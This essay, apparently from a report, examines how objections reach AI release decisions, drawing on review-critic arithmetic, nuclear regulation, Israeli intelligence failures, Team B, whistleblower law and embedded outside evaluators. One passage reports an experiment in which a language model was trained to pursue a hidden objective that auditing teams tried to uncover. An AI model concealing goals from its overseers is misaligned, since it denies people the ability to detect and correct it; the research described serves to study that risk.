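Their other explanation is that most techniques push judgments in only one direction. An exercise that reduces overconfidence can leave analysts underconfident, and an agency that measures only overconfidence will count it as a success. Premortems and assigned critics also push towards caution, so a test has to measure whether they make people too cautious.

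### Better judgment or more caution

Suppose a company considers 100 releases, 10 of them unsafe. Its ordinary review stops half of the unsafe ones and wrongly blocks 5% of the safe ones. After the company adds a critic, the review stops 70% of the unsafe releases but wrongly blocks 15% of the safe ones.

| | Unsafe releases stopped | Unsafe releases missed | Safe releases wrongly blocked | Correct decisions |
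|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | 5 | 5 | 4.5 | 90.5 |
| Review with a critic | 7 | 3 | 13.5 | 83.5 |

The critic prevents two unsafe releases but causes nine extra wrongful blocks. Leaving aside the critic's salary, this is worthwhile only if a missed unsafe release does more than 4.5 times as much harm as a wrongful block. It certainly is if the model could help someone start an epidemic, but it may not be if the worst failure is a few days of embarrassing answers.

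The critic could appear helpful or harmful depending on the measure used. A study would report a 40% improvement if it counted unsafe releases stopped, but would report that the critic did harm if it counted correct decisions.

Neither count shows whether the critic made reviewers better at telling safe systems from unsafe ones, but signal detection theory offers a way to check. The theory assumes that each proposal produces some level of worry, that unsafe proposals produce more on average, and that the company blocks everything above a threshold. If worry follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of proposal, the figures imply that the two averages are 1.64 standard deviations apart in ordinary review and 1.56 with the critic.

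On these assumptions, the critic made the company more cautious but no better at telling safe releases from unsafe ones. The company could have achieved the same effect without a critic by lowering its threshold for blocking a release. Ordinary review with a threshold low enough to block 13.5 safe releases would have stopped about 7.3 unsafe ones, slightly more than the critic did. A critic who helped the company tell them apart might stop seven unsafe releases while still blocking only 4.5 safe ones.

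Most of the research on dissent does not allow this calculation. In the devil's-advocacy experiments, for instance, researchers mainly rated written plans or counted ideas, and a group could have written an excellent critique while rejecting every proposal. A company can do better by recording what each procedure blocked as well as what it caught.

### How far the results apply to AI releases

A company that makes a handful of major releases a year has too few to repeat these experiments on its own decisions. Suppose one procedure stops 50% of unsafe releases and another stops 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference with the usual statistical test, researchers would need about 93 unsafe proposals under each procedure. If one proposal in ten is unsafe, that means about 930 proposals for each.

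Feedback is scarce too, and the most successful methods depend on it. Before the final season, Atanasov and colleagues had 346 resolved questions from three earlier seasons for identifying good forecasters and tuning their formulas. An AI company could score its reviewers on scheduled test results, which arrive within days. It is not yet known whether skill at predicting test results carries over to predicting serious incidents.

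Few people are well enough informed to judge a new model, so a company cannot count on the averaging that makes large crowds accurate. Opening a market to the public would bring in more traders but no new evidence. Richard Borghesi, who studies prediction markets at the University of South Florida, says of public bets on science that markets are less informative when traders lack specialist knowledge (*How prediction markets could forecast the future of science*, Scientific American, 2026). *Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods* found markets particularly valuable when several members of a group had valid information. In the running example, only two people have such information, and they have read the same logs.

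None of the head-to-head studies above asked anyone to judge an AI system's safety, but a 2025 experiment at Anthropic came closer. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams who did not know the objective to investigate the model. Three teams found the objective. The fourth, which could only query the model and had no access to its internal workings or training data, did not. This suggests that access to evidence matters a great deal, though there were only four teams and the experiment did not compare ways of running a discussion.

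The same approach could supply the unsafe cases that real releases don't provide. Researchers could prepare a few dozen models, plant serious faults in some, and randomly assign review panels to free discussion, private estimates, an assigned critic or a market. The set would have to include sound models that look suspicious. All four of Anthropic's teams examined the same faulty model, so a team that called every model faulty would have done as well as one that could distinguish faulty models from sound ones.

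## How an objection reaches the decision

In Anthropic's experiment, a team that found the hidden objective only had to report it to the researchers who had planted it. A reviewer who finds a fault before a real release has to get her objection to someone who can stop the release, often through managers who want it to go ahead. Five things have to happen, and each can go wrong:

1. *Someone records the objection.* The record should keep the reviewer's own words and her evidence. In a summary, "two reviewers say 30% because of these logs" can turn into "some reviewers asked for more testing".
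2. *The record reaches a person who can change the decision.* It may stop with a manager whose project it would delay, or arrive after the launch.
3. *That person answers in writing.* "We have considered your concerns" is not an answer. In the running example, a real one would be: "We think the test set-up was faulty. Engineers will repair it and repeat the test by Thursday, and the release will wait."
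4. *The objector can appeal.* An appeal is worth little if the same executive hears it, or if the company releases the model in the meantime.
5. *The organisation protects the objector.* Retaliation is hard to prove when it takes the form of a poor appraisal or a missing invitation to the next review.

### Disagreement at a nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian nuclear plants, has worked on this problem for decades. In an early draft of its rules, *Proposed policy and procedures for differing professional opinions*, the NRC promised that managers would hear and consider employees' opinions and protect the employees against retaliation "in any form".

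Staff start by talking to their supervisor, which the NRC expects to settle most disagreements. An employee who still disagrees with a draft that she helped to write or review can file a "non-concurrence". Once the agency has settled its position, she can file a differing professional opinion, which the NRC (2015) calls a "conscientious expression of a judgment or position" that departs from the established one. A panel examines the opinion, and the employee may suggest one of the panel's members. A senior manager reads the panel's report and issues a written decision, which the employee can appeal, in most cases to the agency's top executive.

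The non-concurrence is the more useful model for a release review because it arrives before anyone has committed to a decision. A company could copy it by attaching each written objection to the draft recommendation, so the executive reads both together.

According to an NRC presentation, a non-concurrence is meant to ensure that a differing view is "heard, understood, and considered". It does not commit the agency to agree. Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, filed a differing professional opinion in 2013. He argued that the plant should not run until its owner had shown that its equipment could withstand the stronger shaking that newly studied faults might cause. A panel disagreed with him. The agency rejected his appeal in 2014, and no large earthquake has tested either view since then.

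The NRC has evaluated the programme several times, starting with an audit by its inspector general in 2000. The NRC's *2002 Special Review Panel Report* (2002) describes a panel of managers, with one union representative, that the agency set up in 2001 to judge how effective the programme was. The NRC then rewrote the rules so extensively that it did not mark the individual changes. A later NRC review again collected complaints about both formal routes and drafted recommendations to address the most common ones. Even a well-developed procedure has therefore needed repeated repair. But this history cannot show whether dissenters were right more often than their managers. To find that out, someone would have to count how often each side was right in cases that later events settled.

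Few people use the formal routes. NRC charts show no more than 25 non-concurrences in any year from 2007 to 2019, at an agency with several thousand employees. Informal talks may have settled most disputes, or people may have doubted that filing was worth the trouble.

Each case also takes experts' time. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a group that promotes advanced reactors, wants the agency to hear differing views "without consuming disproportionate resources" and to scale its response to the safety stakes. An AI company could do the same by reserving panels and appeals for objections that would change a release decision. Someone other than the manager being criticized should then decide which objections qualify.

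### Israeli warnings before October 2023

Israeli military intelligence set up a devil's-advocate unit after Egypt and Syria attacked by surprise in October 1973. Military intelligence analysts had explained away the signs of war because they believed Egypt would not attack until it had better aircraft and missiles. The unit's Aramaic name, *Ipcha Mistabra*, means roughly "the opposite is more likely".

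Fifty years later the unit did its job. According to a report by the television station Channel 12, relayed in The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, the head of the unit warned four times in the three weeks before 7 October 2023 that Hamas, which ruled Gaza, could soon start a confrontation. He sent two of the warnings in writing to all senior decision-makers in the army and the government. On that day Hamas invaded southern Israel, killing nearly 1,200 people and taking 251 hostages.

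"A confrontation" could mean much less than an invasion, and the detailed evidence came from analysts elsewhere. Lawfare describes a report by Unit 8200, the army's electronic intelligence unit, on an exercise in which Hamas practised taking over a mock army outpost. In the report, the unit warned of a plan to seize 200 to 250 hostages. A sergeant in the unit also emailed senior officers that the plan was no longer only on paper. According to the Institute for Defense Analyses, a lieutenant colonel replied to her warnings, "It sounds imaginary to me".

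Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, reached a similar conclusion about itself. Its inquiry found that Israel had learned of a Hamas invasion plan as early as 2018, but that the agency had not considered it a realistic threat (Michigan Public, 2025).

Yaron Finkelman, then head of the army's Operations Division, did take the plan seriously. According to Ynet, he used a classified meeting in July 2022 to order preparations for a war based on it. Nobody carried out the order. A written answer to an objection therefore needs a named person to do the work, a deadline, and someone to check that it was done.

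These warnings are easy to pick out now, but how much weight the unit's letters deserved in September 2023 also depends on how often it had warned of attacks that never came. The Hoover Institution's *Who Should Provide Strategic Warning to Israel* (2025) considers how Israel should divide responsibility for warning of war. A new division would help if warnings had got lost between agencies, but several of these warnings reached the right people, who did not believe them.

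### Outside critics who won

In 1976 the director of the CIA, George H. W. Bush, let outside experts write a rival to the official estimate of Soviet nuclear forces. The best-known group, Team B, was led by the historian Richard Pipes and examined Soviet aims. It used the government's secret evidence but started from different assumptions, so the exercise resembled dialectical inquiry. The organisers deliberately chose members who were already more pessimistic about the Soviet threat than government analysts.

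Unlike the Israeli unit, Team B changed its readers' minds. *From the Archives* (National Institute for Public Policy, 2025) credits it with changing how the CIA assessed the Soviet Union and with exposing errors such as "mirror-imaging", the assumption that Soviet leaders thought as Americans did. *Team B*, a retrospective written ten years after the exercise, treats it as part of America's move away from relying on the threat of mutual destruction.

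Several of the team's estimates were wrong. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984. The true number was about 235, according to Anne Hessing Cahn, a former arms-control official who wrote about the episode in 1993. Team B found no evidence of a Soviet system for detecting submarines without using sound, but suggested that the Soviets might have deployed one. It also stressed the danger that the Soviet Union was seeking the ability to destroy American missiles in a first strike. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) argues that the outcome of such an attack would have been highly uncertain, and that the capability would probably have brought no political gains.

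The people who reviewed Team B disagreed about it, and the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence published *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) with separate views from its members. The CIA had lost interest by then. Its *SSCI Statement on A/B Team* (1978), a memo about the committee's press statement, called that statement "a dead horse which has shown no improvement with age".

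| Case | Did decision-makers hear it? | Did they act on it? | Was it right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peck's opinion on Diablo Canyon, 2013 | Yes, through a panel and an appeal | No | Unknown |
| Devil's-advocate unit, September 2023 | Yes, twice in writing | No | Yes, though not specific |
| Order to prepare for Hamas's plan, 2022 | Yes | Only on paper | Yes |
| Team B, 1976 | Yes | To a large extent | Partly on method, wrong on several estimates |

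Rules can guarantee that decision-makers hear an objection. A rule that made them obey every objection would have helped Israel in 2023, but it would also have turned Team B's mistaken bomber forecast into policy. Instead of ignoring or obeying a critic, decision-makers can test the claim. If officials had asked Team B what evidence would show that the submarine detector did not exist, Team B might have had to admit that it had none in mind.

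### Who can stop a release

OpenAI's leaders decide on releases, but the company says that the board and its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees them, can delay a release "until safety concerns are addressed". Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, adds that under agreements with two state attorneys general, directors may consider only the company's mission in safety decisions, not stockholders' financial interests. If a worried reviewer's objection reaches the committee, its members therefore have both the power to delay the release and a duty to consider the objection.

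OpenAI's published promises about advice are weaker. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* lists "consultation with internal and external experts" among the sources for a risk assessment. Elsewhere, OpenAI says that outside assessments help to "inform responsible deployment decisions". Both statements commit the company to seeking advice, but not to recording a minority view, answering it or showing it to the board, so a reviewer outvoted ten to two could not use either to demand a reply.

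### Reporting channels and three dismissals

OpenAI employees can also report concerns outside their own teams through an anonymous "Integrity Line", which the company opened in April 2024. OpenAI's compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible breaches of law or policy, and some issues may go to the board's audit committee. The company says staff have the right to report to government agencies, but it distinguishes between raising a concern and revealing trade secrets.

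That distinction is hard to apply when the evidence for a concern is a log from an unreleased model. Misconduct rules are also poorly suited to doubts about safety. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) begins its list of concerns with potential misconduct, such as getting around financial controls or failing to keep legal records. Ten colleagues could sincerely believe that a test set-up was faulty without anyone having broken a rule. At Anthropic, the May 2025 version of the Responsible Scaling Policy let staff anonymously report possible breaches of the policy, which also leaves out doubts that involve no breach.

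Protecting people who object became an urgent question around the start of October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, an outside organization that examined the break-in. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its AI agents' reasoning.

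OpenAI denies this. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reproduces its statement that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the company does not dismiss anyone for raising concerns. Outsiders cannot tell from these statements which account is correct.

Whoever is right, an engineer who does not know what her three colleagues did cannot tell which conversations with METR would put her own job at risk. OpenAI could reduce that uncertainty without publishing private details by having the Safety and Security Committee review any dismissal of someone who recently raised a safety concern.

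### Whistleblower law and audits

In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a June 2024 letter, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them quiet. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that ordinary whistleblower law did not help because it protects people who report violations of the law, and the dangers these employees feared were not yet illegal. One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, which backed down after press coverage.

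California has filled part of this gap. Since January 2026, its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has protected employees who work on the most serious risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public, even if nobody has broken a law. Large developers must offer an anonymous channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and share the reports with directors every quarter. This comes close to a legal right to a reply, although the developer can report only that an investigation continues. The act limits "catastrophic risk" to events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so an employee who raises a doubt about a smaller incident may not be protected.

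A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect current and former employees and contractors who report security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026. It was still pending in November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

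Illinois's frontier AI law requires audits, which gives outsiders a legal role that does not depend on a company's goodwill. How much this helps a dissenter depends on what the auditor checks. If the auditor checks only whether a company followed its own written rules, and those rules don't require anyone to answer objections, the company could ignore every objection and still pass. An auditor could instead ask for a list of the objections to each release and the reply to each one.

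Congress may replace these state rules. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers of the most capable systems to submit to review by independent verification organisations. The office of a sponsor of the wider package said the bill would put the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

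### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee level" access. Later that month, six companies signed the White House accord, a voluntary commitment to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports.

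Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had begun work. Anthropic's reasoning was that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, but outsiders can see the evidence and publish their conclusions. METR already knew the company from its earlier reviews of risk reports. The month after, OpenAI named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give the terms of two of these arrangements:

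| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people, with access roughly equal to that of the company's risk assessment teams | Six weeks with a handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety-case documents |
| Limits | No customer data, privileged legal material or model architecture | OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access |
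| Publication | No company veto on findings about risks, incidents and practices; METR can publicly question redactions | Transluce controls the text, but OpenAI can request redactions and bars results on internal-only models |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo's terms at OpenAI also fall short of employee access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, and chooses which staff Apollo may speak to. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. A worried reviewer would be unlikely to use this channel.

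OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to act voluntarily, but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge.

Under Transluce's agreement, the Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions directly to the committee. An outside objection will therefore reach people who can delay a release, even if the public never sees all of it. The committee does not have to reply, and the pilot covers OpenAI's tests rather than any particular release.

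Publication can also come too late to affect a decision. Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them (*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). That is sensible for a working attack on a safeguard, but if assessors find that a model is unsafe to release, delaying publication would be harmless only if the release were delayed too.

### Permanent critics and false alarms

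Experiments on role-played dissent suggest that people discount a critic whose job is to object, as a permanent critic's is. Suppose a company considers 100 releases, 10 of them unsafe, and its critic objects to nine of the unsafe ones and 60 of the safe ones. Only nine of the 69 objections (13%) are right, so an executive who already knew that 10% of releases were unsafe learns very little from an objection. Now suppose the critic can comment on anything but saves a formal "stop" for the worst cases, and uses it on six unsafe releases and six safe ones. Half of those formal objections are right, so each deserves a serious delay.

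A good critic will still raise false alarms. If a critic correctly estimates a 30% chance of a problem in each of three independent cases, there is about a 34% chance (0.7³) that no problem occurs in any of them, and by then colleagues may have stopped listening. A company should therefore judge a critic by many scored predictions, such as predictions of test results, rather than by whether the last warning came true.

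Rotating the critics can keep every objection from being associated with one person's reputation for pessimism, and it brings in people who have recently worked on the systems. But someone who will return to a product team next year has a reason to go easy on it, and skilled critics take time to train. A small permanent office with members on fixed terms would be a reasonable compromise, if the company also guarantees them a later job outside the control of the managers they criticised.

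Money creates a similar problem for outsiders. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, and Transluce takes none from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. Anthropic will pay another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, directly. Anthropic and Accenture also run a joint business group, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes an open letter in which evaluators argued against such commercial ties. Evaluators with independent funding don't have to fear losing a client, but they may still fear losing access, because the companies choose who evaluates them. A regulator that assigned evaluators and paid them from a levy on developers would address both fears.

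Publishing dissents would let outsiders compare them with later events. The US intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons in October 2002 recorded the State Department's view that the evidence did not show a revived nuclear weapons programme. The dissent was right but did not prevent the war, though the written record later let investigators see who had doubted the claim and why. Publication can also reveal secrets, and dissenters may start writing with newspaper readers in mind, as critics of Team B suspected when its conclusions leaked. An AI company could give its board each dissent and the reply to it before the decision, then publish both after a fixed delay, removing only details that would help an attacker.
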